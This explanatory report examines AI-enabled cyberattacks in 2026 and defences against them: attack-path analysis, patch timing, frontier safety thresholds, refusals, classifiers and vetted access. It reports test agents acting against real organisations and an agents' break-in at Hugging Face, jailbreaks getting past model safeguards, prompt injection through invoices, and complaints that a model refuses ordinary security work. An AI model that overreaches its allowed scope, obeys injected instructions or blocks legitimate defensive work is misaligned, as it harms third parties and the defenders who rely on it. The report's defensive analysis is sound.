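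Attackers may also not want so much autonomy. Staying in contact with an agent leaves more traces for investigators, which gives operators a reason to let it work alone. But a spy agency may insist on approving any step that could start an international crisis, and a criminal wants to be certain of receiving the money. Much of the added risk doesn't require full autonomy. A person who picks the targets and spends a few minutes on each attack can already cause far more harm than one who needs a week, so the arrival of fully autonomous agents is a poor test of when to act. Loss of control depends much more on full autonomy, but Ee and colleagues think losing control of the earliest agents is unlikely.

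### Does attack or defence gain more?

Long before language models, scholars disagreed about whether cyber conflict favours attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that they seem to lean towards the view that it does, but have reached no consensus.

#### The case that attackers gain first

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. Attackers mostly need to answer questions such as whether an exploit exists for a given flaw. As Martin reports, Chismon points out that an exploit either works or doesn't, and automated tools do well when success is this clear. Defenders often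 have no such signal, because a quiet week may mean that the protection worked or that nobody attacked.

Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attack that goes wrong may simply fail, whereas a defender acts on the live system its organisation depends on. A bad patch can cut off staff who work remotely, and a new firewall rule can stop the company from taking orders. Chismon concludes that a person still has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows the defender down. In tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, one defending agent locked itself out of the network it was protecting.

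This contrast is slightly overstated. Failures can hurt attackers too, as the cost calculation showed, and some defensive work has a clear measure of success. For example, a developer can run a known exploit against a repaired program to see whether it still works, then run the program's ordinary tests to see whether the repair broke anything. Chismon's argument is strongest for changes to a running company network, where nobody has a complete list of what depends on what. He accepts that AI can help defenders with low-risk work, such as summarising reports of new threats.

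#### The case that defenders gain in the long run

Defenders own the systems they protect, so they can look for weaknesses every day without hiding, using source code and network records that outsiders usually lack. They can also fix what they find, and a software maker's fix protects every customer who installs it. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, stressed this opportunity in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, saying that the British government was using AI to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to discover. Another senior NCSC official has warned about the imbalance.

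Software makers are already repairing flaws at an unusual rate. According to Martin, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said in November that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received patches for more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in one month. Attackers can no longer use a flaw once everyone has patched it. But they can also use a published patch to work out where the flaw is, as the exploit_agent case showed. A faster supply of patches can therefore temporarily increase the risk to an organisation that takes weeks to install updates.

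#### How the balance can change with investment

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) offers a way to connect the two cases by modelling what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. It uses contest success functions, which are formulas that turn each side's investment into a chance of winning. In its simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when both spend little and the defender when both spend a lot.

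An invented example shows how this can happen. A program has ten hidden flaws, and the attacker and the defender search equally hard, so each has the same chance f of finding any particular flaw. The attacker succeeds by finding at least one that the defender hasn't fixed. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker's chance of success is

1 − (1 − f × (1 − f))¹⁰

In the last column of the table below, we instead assume that the defender fixes only 80% of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them.

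| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker succeeds, all found flaws fixed | Attacker succeeds, 80% fixed in time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker when searching is weak, because the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. Once both sides can find nearly every flaw, few are left for the attacker. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests that this pattern may help explain the effects of AI that mainly scales up existing abilities. AI agents that search for flaws fit that description fairly well.

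The last column shows how much repair matters. At a 99% discovery rate, leaving a fifth of the known flaws open raises the attacker's chance from 9% to 90%. Finding more flaws barely helps the defender unless they are also fixed. The example exaggerates the risk because it assumes that any one flaw is enough for a successful attack, whereas a real intruder often needs several steps and can be stopped at any of them. It also assumes a fixed number of flaws, although developers keep writing new code.

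Chismon's argument and the defenders' case therefore mostly apply to different times and organisations. A large software company that can test and release a repair in a day may benefit from AI quite soon. A hospital with old equipment that nobody can safely update may stay in the part of the table where attackers gain, however good discovery tools become. AISI and the NCSC hope that AI will also speed up repair. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists automated mitigation and response as one of three ways to "retain a defender advantage", along with strengthening systems in advance and improving detection. However, many neglected organisations probably don't already have that advantage.

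### How exposed are British networks?

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC judged it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of Britain's enterprise networks. It thought this applied particularly to organisations that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It also said any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

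The NCSC did not say how large the proportion was. It warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and expected defenders to be able to detect most such attacks. Detection helps only if someone responds in time. The judgement also covers only the chance of success, which is one of the four parts of the risk, and not how many attackers will use such models or how much damage they will do. The Zero Energy results came from models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

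### How long can restricted access help?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor users, ban them and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses these controls. As AISI explains, anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model privately, and nobody can recall the copies. Restrictions on the strongest models therefore mainly delay misuse until an open-weight model with similar abilities appears.

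That period lasts only four to six months, according to the NCSC, which cites AISI's work and expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber ability during 2027. Counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026, a lag of that length would end between March and May 2027. In July, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

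A model's lag can differ greatly between skills, which a single figure does not show. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched four-month-old models on AISI's short tasks, but on the cyber ranges it matched only a model that was nearly seven months old. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than short tasks. Its next comparison, conducted with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), covered Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026.

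| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws exploited with the most severe result, of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it averaged 17 steps, closer to Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 and was about five months older. It had also not yet matched any of the leading models' successes on the hardest exploits. AISI cautions that its July estimate can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April, so open-weight models could take longer to catch up on the most dangerous skills.

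Some attackers may face no lag. Martin reports that the NCSC blames the autumn's attacks partly on illegal resellers of access to commercial models. Safeguards on those models may still block some requests, but the reseller hides the attacker's identity. Running an open-weight model also costs money, since the attacker has to own or rent enough computing power, but AISI's prices suggest that this is a weak barrier.

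Even a short lag can help defenders. If the length of attack tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, an attacker five months behind can manage tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. Defenders with early access could use that time to find flaws in their systems before criminals have an equally good tool. The benefit lasts only if they also repair the flaws before the lag ends. Suppose a company finds a dangerous flaw on the day a restricted model appears, but needs nine months to replace the old system that contains it. If a comparable open-weight model arrives after five months, the company is exposed for the other four, even if the original model stays restricted.

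## How do defenders find and cut attack paths first?

A company that needs nine months to replace an old system can make it harder to reach in the meantime. Its administrators can search for attack paths as an attacker would, but with a map of the network that an outsider usually lacks. They then remove a link from a path, for example by installing a patch, closing a network connection or taking a permission away from an account, and search again to see which paths remain.

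### Which link to remove

In the invented network with five paths to the database, an attacker who takes the best path has an 18% chance of success. An attacker who can switch paths after a failure has about a 32% chance. Both figures change when the defender removes a link.

| Link removed | Chance that this step works | Paths cut, of 5 | Best path left | Chance of success by any route |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
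| None | – | 0 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Server to file store | 0.9 | 2 | 0.096 | 0.16 |
| Administrator account to database | 0.8 | 3 | 0.045 | 0.06 |
| File store to database | 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Both links into the database | – | 5 | None | 0 |

A security team that ranked weaknesses one by one would first remove the step from the server to the file store, because it is the easiest for the attacker. Removing it halves the chance of a break-in. Removing the slightly harder step from the administrator account to the database cuts the chance by more than four fifths, because three of the five paths use it. A step that many attack paths share is called a choke point.

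The link from the file store to the database works only one time in ten, and removing it first leaves the best path untouched. But once the administrator link is gone, every remaining path uses the file store link, so removing that next leaves no path to the database. A team that removed the two easiest steps instead would leave one path open, with a 0.02 chance of success. The value of a fix depends on which other fixes are already in place, so the defender has to search again after each one.

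Often the defender can't remove a link because the company still needs to use the database. Suppose a second login check lowers the chance of getting from the administrator account to the database from 0.8 to 0.2. The best path's chance of success then falls to 0.045, the same as if the link were gone. But the chance of success by any route is 0.12, about twice as high as with the link removed, so a defender who measured only the best path would overrate the login check.

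On 5 December 2026, the FBI advised organisations to remove exposures that lie on paths to critical systems and sensitive data, instead of just working down generic severity lists. It said that AI-driven attacks rapidly chain several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control. A severity list is a poor defence against such an attack because each misconfiguration may have a low rating.

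### The smallest set of fixes

It is easy to see that the invented network needs two removals, but finding the fewest on a large network is much harder. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002), by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, proves that the task is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem. Each attack is a set of steps, and the defender wants the shortest list of steps that includes at least one from every attack. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every large case quickly. With 30 possible removals there are about a billion combinations to try, and with 60 about a billion billion.

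Finding the smallest set of fixes that blocks every attack path is hard because one fix can remove several links at once. Standard methods for analysing network flows would find that set quickly if every fix removed exactly one link, but they don't apply when a single patch may close links in a dozen places.

The paper therefore gives a greedy algorithm and proves a limit on how far its answer can be from the best one. A greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the measure that blocks the most remaining attack paths. Suppose there are six paths. One measure blocks paths 1, 2, 4 and 5, another blocks 1, 2 and 3, and a third blocks 4, 5 and 6. The algorithm picks the first measure because it blocks four paths, and then needs the other two as well, although those two alone would have blocked all six. With 1,000 paths, the standard greedy method never picks more than about 7.5 times the minimum number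 of measures.

An error of this kind creates some unnecessary work for the defender but doesn't leave a known path open. A bigger problem in practice may be that the smallest set of measures isn't always the easiest to carry out. Changing one permission can take minutes, while replacing a server can take months, so later methods search for the set that requires the least total effort.

### Paths made of accounts and permissions

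Many links in a company's attack graph don't involve a software flaw. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes an "identity snowball" attack, in which an intruder takes over one machine and uses the privileges of the people logged in to it to attack others. The intruder can then use the privileges of the people logged in to those machines to reach still more.

Suppose a support technician's account can control 500 laptops, and the technician is logged in to 20 of them. An intruder who takes over any of the 20 may be able to use the account to control all 500. A scan for unpatched software could find nothing wrong. The company could cut this attack path by having the technician work from a dedicated machine and connect to the laptops in a way that leaves no reusable login on them.

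Dunagan and colleagues argued that security settings had grown more complicated faster than the tools for managing them had improved. Their system combined attack graphs with machine learning and combinatorial optimisation, which searches a huge number of combinations for a good one.

BloodHound, a free tool released in 2016, made such maps popular among penetration testers. It shows how accounts, groups, machines and permissions connect in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's users and computers. A tester can use the map to look for a short route to an administrator's account, and a defender can use it to find and close that route.

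Companies now sell this as attack path management, which means continuously mapping the paths through accounts and permissions, finding the choke points and removing them. SpecterOps (2025), which makes BloodHound, reports that customers almost always focus on restricting access to the most privileged accounts. It also advises them to find out why paths appear. If a company removes an old permission from one employee but gives the same permission to everyone who joins the department, the path will soon return. SpecterOps has a commercial interest in this advice, but the reasoning is sound.

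The easiest permissions to remove are those that nobody uses. Login records can identify most of them, but they can also make a necessary account look unused. For example, an account that restores backups may sit idle for two years and then be essential the day after an attack.

### An attacker who responds

When a defender removes a link, the attacker can take the best remaining path. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a choice and the other sees it and responds. The defender should therefore judge each option by the attacker's best response to it, as in the table of removed links.

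The defender can sometimes do better by being unpredictable. Suppose the invented company has to keep both links into the database but has enough staff to watch one of them each night, and that watching a link always stops an attack there. If the staff always watch the administrator link, the attacker goes through the file store and succeeds with probability 0.045. If they instead choose at random each night, watching the administrator link 80% of the time, the attacker's chances are

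through the administrator account: 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036

through the file store: 0.8 × 0.045 = 0.036

The attacker now does equally well on either route, and no other split gives a lower figure. This works even if the attacker knows the 80% rule, as long as each night's choice stays secret.

Such models assume that the attacker finds the best reply. Language-model agents often chose poor routes in laboratory tests, so the models may overestimate the danger from some of these agents. Overestimating the danger is usually safer for a defender than underestimating it, especially as agents improve.

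Decoys make an attacker's checks less reliable and can also reveal an intruder. A decoy is a machine, account or file that looks useful but that no employee needs, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. If one of ten servers is a decoy, an intruder who tries three at random has a 30% chance of touching it, and one who tries all ten is certain to. This is a disadvantage for the agentic offensive frameworks in use in autumn 2026, whose searches the NCSC described as exhaustive, according to Martin.

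AI agents might well fall for decoys. In tests by Peng and colleagues, one false flag misled agents running on three different models. But that flag was part of a puzzle, so the result is only indirect evidence about decoys in a company's network, and a stronger model might check more carefully. Decoys also need upkeep to stay convincing, and a poorly isolated one gives the intruder another machine to work from.

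### Spotting an intruder and shutting them out

NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in, because zero-days are hard to prevent and AI leaves less time to patch newly published flaws. The defender then has to notice the intruder before they reach anything valuable.

The British NCSC says the AI agent frameworks it has seen so far are noisy and easy to detect, though future ones may be designed with more emphasis on stealth.

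A defender can also look for unusual connections. *Breaking The Attack Graph* (Simakov, 2018) describes a method that learns how likely each user is to connect from one computer to another, then graphs each day's logins and deletes the likely ones. If the remaining links form a star, with one machine connecting to many others, someone may be exploring the network from that machine, while a chain may be someone moving from machine to machine. The method could miss an intruder who was already active during the learning period, or one who follows an administrator's usual routes.

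Some attackers using ARTEX gained privileged access in under three hours, so detecting an attack doesn't help much if the response takes until morning. The FBI therefore recommends that software automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, with staff reviewing the case afterwards.

The cost of isolating computers automatically depends on how often the detection software is wrong. Suppose a company has 5,000 laptops and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand each day, so it isolates five uncompromised laptops a day. If a real intrusion happens once every 100 days, there are 500 mistakes for each real case. At $200 of lost work per mistake, that comes to $100,000, which is worth paying if isolation prevents more damage than that. But wrongly isolating the server that takes customers' orders might cost as much as all the other mistakes together.

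The NCSC's Dave Chismon, by contrast, argued that a person has to weigh each defensive action. The two positions are easier to reconcile if a company sorts actions by how much harm a mistake would do. Software could isolate a laptop or end a login session immediately, while a person decides whether to shut down the order system. Alarms from decoys suit automatic responses particularly well because employees have little reason to set them off.

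### How quickly to patch

In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US civilian federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws faster and let them postpone work on less dangerous ones. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* lists the four criteria:

- whether the affected system faces the internet
- whether attackers are already known to exploit the flaw
- whether they can automate the exploit
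- how much control it gives them

Agencies have three days to patch flaws that meet three of the four criteria. Earlier orders allowed 15 days for the most critical flaws and 30 for another urgent group, according to *CISA Tells US Agencies to Fix Security Bugs* (2026). At one agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait until the next system update. This makes the deadline more realistic than it sounds, though the figures come from a single agency.

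The agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to adopt the new timetable. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, made matching rules mandatory by the same date.

KSL's *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* reports that an agency can disable a vulnerable system or take it off the internet instead of patching it. Either action removes a link from the attack graph, even if no patch exists. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC advised organisations on 1 December to first take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, then put many of the others behind a login system or private network, and patch what remains "within hours (rather than days)".

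Figures from 2021 support patching quickly but also show its limits. CISA found that attackers had exploited about 4% of known flaws. Of those, they used 42% on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. Patching after two days instead of 28 would have come before the first attacks on about a quarter of the exploited flaws, but no patching deadline could have come before the attacks on the day of disclosure. A quick patch still helps in those cases, because most organisations are not among the first victims.

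Many organisations are far from meeting these deadlines. Tenable, which sells security software, cites a Verizon report showing that the share of known exploited flaws that organisations had fully fixed fell in 2025, from 38% the year before. The work is also growing. Martin quotes the NCSC's chief executive as saying that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update.

Patches can also break things. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes a letter from the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. The chair warns that faster patching could cause operational problems if firms can't safely adapt how they test changes and recover from failures.

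A company can compare the risk of installing an untested patch with the risk of delaying it for testing. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a failure that costs $50,000, so testing it first saves $1,000 on average. If each day of delay carries a 0.1% chance of a break-in that costs $500,000, waiting costs an average of $500 a day, and testing is worthwhile for up to two days. If automated attacks triple the daily chance of a break-in, that limit falls to 16 hours. The company could reduce both risks by closing the exposed connection while it tests the patch.

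A patch also does not remove an intruder who has already used the flaw. CISA therefore requires agencies to check some systems for signs of a break-in before patching them, even though this adds work at an urgent time.

### Passwords and keys that expire

Patching does not stop an attacker who has a valid password or one of the keys that programs use to log in to each other. These keys may stay valid for years after everyone has forgotten them, and Martin quotes the NCSC's warning that AI can find such a key in minutes.

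The FBI recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens that allow only a specific task. If a token lasts an hour and an attacker steals it at a random moment, it works for another 30 minutes on average. A fast agent can do a lot in that time, and an attacker who still controls the machine may be able to request a new token. The narrow permissions may therefore protect the company more than the short life does. But the company then depends on the service that issues the tokens, and other programs may stop working if that service fails.

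For human users, the NCSC recommends passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on a device. Where passkeys can't be used, it recommends a second login check, particularly for remote access and privileged accounts.

A company's own AI tools can create attack paths that few maps include. If an AI assistant reads incoming invoices and can also make payments, anyone who can send an invoice has a possible path to the company's money. The FBI warns that attackers can hide instructions in such documents. It advises companies to build these systems so that they can't make payments, change records or alter settings without a person's approval. Getting approval takes up some of the time that the assistant was meant to save.

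### Testing all year round

An attack path that opens on a random day stays open for an average of six months before the next annual penetration test, but three and a half days before the next weekly one. The FBI recommends automated testing for this reason, and because periodic tests measure how well a company resists attacks carried out at human speed.

In July 2026, the NCSC set out a vision of defenders using two kinds of AI agents. According to Futurescot, "red" agents would look for weaknesses, while "blue" agents would detect and contain intruders. The red agents seem closer to practical use, since agents can already find paths through test networks. Blue agents have to make changes to live systems, where mistakes do more damage.

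A test that finds no attack path doesn't prove that a network is safe. If an agent finds an existing path in 60% of its runs, a single run has a 40% chance of missing it, while five independent runs have only about a 1% chance of all missing it. Runs of the same model probably miss some of the same paths, so repeating the test helps less than this calculation suggests. A different model or a human expert might find more.

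An agent can also attack the wrong target. In a government-backed assessment in July 2026, researchers found 19 instances across 10 runs of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to attack an open-source software project, which could have put the project's users at risk. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no evidence of real harm. A company that tests its network with an agent needs to restrict what the agent can reach and be able to stop it quickly.

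### What the map leaves out

Even experts can leave an attack path open in a small, new network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the builders of Zero Energy, who included SpecterOps, had modelled the likely threats in advance but missed a misconfiguration that let agents reach internal services directly.

In an older network, the map may also be out of date. Jha and colleagues called drawing attack graphs by hand tedious, error-prone and impractical for large systems. Software has since automated most of that work, but people keep changing jobs, installing programs and granting permissions. If 2% of the links change each week, about 18% will have changed after ten weeks. An old map can omit a new path, or lead administrators to spend a week closing a path that no longer exists.

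People's mistakes are even harder to map. A graph can show that an employee's account leads to the database, but not whether the employee will approve a fraudulent login request. The administrator has to assume that someone eventually will, and check how far an intruder could then get.

The same approach works for unknown flaws, which MulVAL can represent by adding hypothetical flaws to its model of a network. An intruder could start almost anywhere, so it makes sense to cut links close to the most valuable systems first. Removing an unnecessary permission on the database helps whether the intruder came in through a zero-day, a stolen password or a forgotten server, but not if the undiscovered flaw is in the database itself.

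## What can model developers and governments do?

A model developer can hinder every attacker who relies on its model, because the developer decides what the model will help with and who can use it. A company that closes an attack path, by comparison, protects only its own network. Governments can require or overrule some of the developer's decisions. Developers and governments both have to account for defenders, who need much of the same help as attackers.

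### Deciding when a model needs stronger protection

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how the industry group's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) approach cyber risks from their models. A developer first builds a threat scenario by picking a very bad outcome, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and working out who might attempt it, which techniques they would use and how much harm would follow. It then looks for what holds those attackers back and tests whether its model would remove that obstacle.

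The developer also sets a threshold at which it must take further precautions. The threshold could be based on the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure, but more computing power doesn't always make a model more dangerous. Basing it on risk would be more direct, but nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Most companies therefore use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. Two are common across the industry: the model can give people with little expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks, or it can carry out whole attacks without human intervention.

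The table summarises the thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The required responses come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Sufficiently reduce the risk before release |
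| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Also reduce the risk during development |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Review the remaining risk, with a documented argument for safety, before outside release |

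These definitions leave a lot to judgement. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies haven't agreed on how much help is "significant" or what makes a target well protected. Most thresholds also barely cover attackers who are already skilled. It is unclear how to compare a model that helps thousands of novices a little with one that helps a single attacker a lot.

The Forum's report also quotes a cyber threshold for Anthropic, but the report came out eleven days before Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has no cyber entry in its table of thresholds. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California law.

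OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a threshold changing what a company did. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some training, partly in response to OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

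By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because its training data might have contained some of the answers, OpenAI also tested it on 20 flaws disclosed more recently. It did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two zero-days. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, and built working exploits for them.

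OpenAI released Astra broadly two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Reaching the highest threshold delayed the release and changed its conditions, but didn't prevent it. The release depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, which OpenAI judged itself. Other companies' policies have the same weakness. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* finds that Anthropic's new public risk reports add transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google DeepMind's reliance on internal judgement.

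### Refusals

The most basic safeguard is to train the model to decline harmful requests. Developers show it examples of good responses, then reward it for responding in similar ways. This changes the model's behavior but leaves the underlying ability in place, so the model can still comply with a harmful request.

Refusals have become more reliable. When testers tried to get around the safeguards to obtain forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. The failure rate fell to about a fifth of what it had been.

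Even so, an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. If the developer closed the account after three attempts, the chance would be 23%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a banned user may return, but the calculation shows why developers don't rely on refusals alone.

### Monitoring and account bans

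Developers also run separate programs, called classifiers, that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Some are language models, while others use less computing power and inspect the main model's internal activity. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses classifiers to decide whether to allow, monitor or block cyber requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it offers to the public.

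Developers can quickly fix a known weakness by adding a classifier. After researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use that method, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). That figure covers one weakness, so it can't be compared with Astra's 91.5%, which comes from a broader set of tests.

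Requests that look harmless individually may look suspicious together, so developers also monitor how an account behaves over time. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and checks more of their activity. As a last resort, developers ban accounts. Anthropic banned the 832 accounts in its study of malicious cyber activity, but the number of bans doesn't show how many users gave up and how many switched to another model.

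OpenAI estimates that monitoring its own training and tests adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. Checking customers' requests for misuse may add more or less than that.

Monitoring for misuse also reduces customers' privacy, because a developer has to keep requests to investigate patterns in them. Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days in almost all cases for Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. The company says it doesn't train models on the data and logs every time an employee looks at it. A hospital or law firm may still be unwilling to leave confidential material with a supplier for a month.

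### The same request from two people

To check whether a temporary fix works, an administrator might ask a model whether a newly published flaw can be exploited on a particular kind of server. An attacker looking for a way in could ask the same question in identical words. Stricter refusals therefore stop some attackers but also hinder people trying to protect their networks.

When legitimate requests far outnumber attackers' requests, even an accurate classifier can block mostly legitimate ones. In a hypothetical case, a developer receives a million security-related requests, 100 of them from attackers. A classifier catches 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than one in 100 blocked requests is harmful.

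Some defenders have complained about Fable 5 for this reason. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, as saying it rejects anything even loosely related to security, including reading a blog post. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, said asking it to write secure code set off the safeguards. These are individual reports and don't show how often the problem occurs, but Anthropic described the safeguards as "still stricter than would be ideal".

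OpenAI likewise expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. Better training can somewhat reduce the conflict. In a set of high-risk scenarios not limited to security, OpenAI found that Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. But training can't help a model tell two people apart if they send the same words and it knows nothing else about them.

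### Vetted access for defenders

Developers can get that extra information by checking who the user is. In 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber through Trusted Access for Cyber. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress by the Frontier Model Forum's director, describes both programmes, which aim to help trusted security staff find and repair flaws before attackers can use them.

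OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. It released the model to the public with strict safeguards and gave a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber abilities. It planned to extend that access to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Vetted access handles the dual-use problem better than refusals because the answer to a request can depend on who sends it. However, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that applicants can fake credentials, that people change employers, and that a legitimate organisation can employ someone with bad intentions. Checking people by hand is also slow.

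Small organisations may have the most trouble getting into an access programme. Meserole expects AI attacks to be especially hard on small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. They are also the least likely to have the staff to apply for such a programme or make use of it. They may still benefit indirectly if a large software company uses its access to fix a product they rely on, but that would not fix a flaw in, for example, a small hospital's own settings.

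The harm that vetted access prevents is hard to judge from a list of repaired flaws, because attackers might never have found some of those flaws. A better measure would be the number of flaws defenders repaired before a comparable model became widely available.

### Removing attack material from training

A developer can also try to stop the model from acquiring the ability by leaving material about attacks out of its training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October 2026, The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

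The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. This is probably because much of the skill needed for hacking, such as understanding code and correcting errors, comes from general programming ability. Moonshot could hardly remove that without ruining the model for ordinary work.

Other techniques try to erase specific knowledge from a model after training or teach it plausible falsehoods. The Frontier Model Forum calls these methods largely experimental and says developers don't widely use them against cyberattacks. All of them also make the model less useful to defenders, who need to understand attacks to stop them. Developers can't solve this by giving vetted defenders more access, because the model itself lacks the ability they need.

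Measures that keep an ability out of a model still have some effect after the developer has lost control of the model. That matters for Moonshot, which, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro public in November. Someone with the weights can retrain the model, but restoring a missing ability probably takes more work than removing a refusal.

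### Where control of hosted models ends

Apart from removing training material, these measures do little against an attacker who runs an open-weight model elsewhere.

Restrictions on one model can also become less effective as other models spread. Meserole warns about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model can acquire the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards, and if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run it. Distillation has many legitimate uses, so he is concerned about companies that do it on a large scale against the original developer's terms.

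With resold access, the attacker still uses the developer's computers but hides behind the reseller's account. Banning that account may cut off many attackers at once, along with any customers who didn't know the access was illegal. The reseller can open new accounts, so bans work only if the developer keeps finding them.

Model developers cannot control copied frameworks. Copies of ARTEX, for example, kept circulating after its maker withdrew the code in October 2026. A framework still needs a language model, so the developers of hosted models can block the ARTEX users they detect. But attackers mostly ran it on Chinese models with no visible safeguards.

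The dispute over restricting models is mainly about this substitution. In the invented classifier example, suppose each harmful request it stops prevents $20,000 of damage on average and each wrongly blocked request costs a defender $50 of lost time. The classifier then prevents $1.9 million of damage at a cost of about $500,000. If attackers can usually get the same help from an open-weight model, the classifier might prevent only a tenth as much damage, or $190,000, and would no longer be worth the cost. Strict safeguards therefore make most sense for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have, and developers should review these safeguards as those models catch up.

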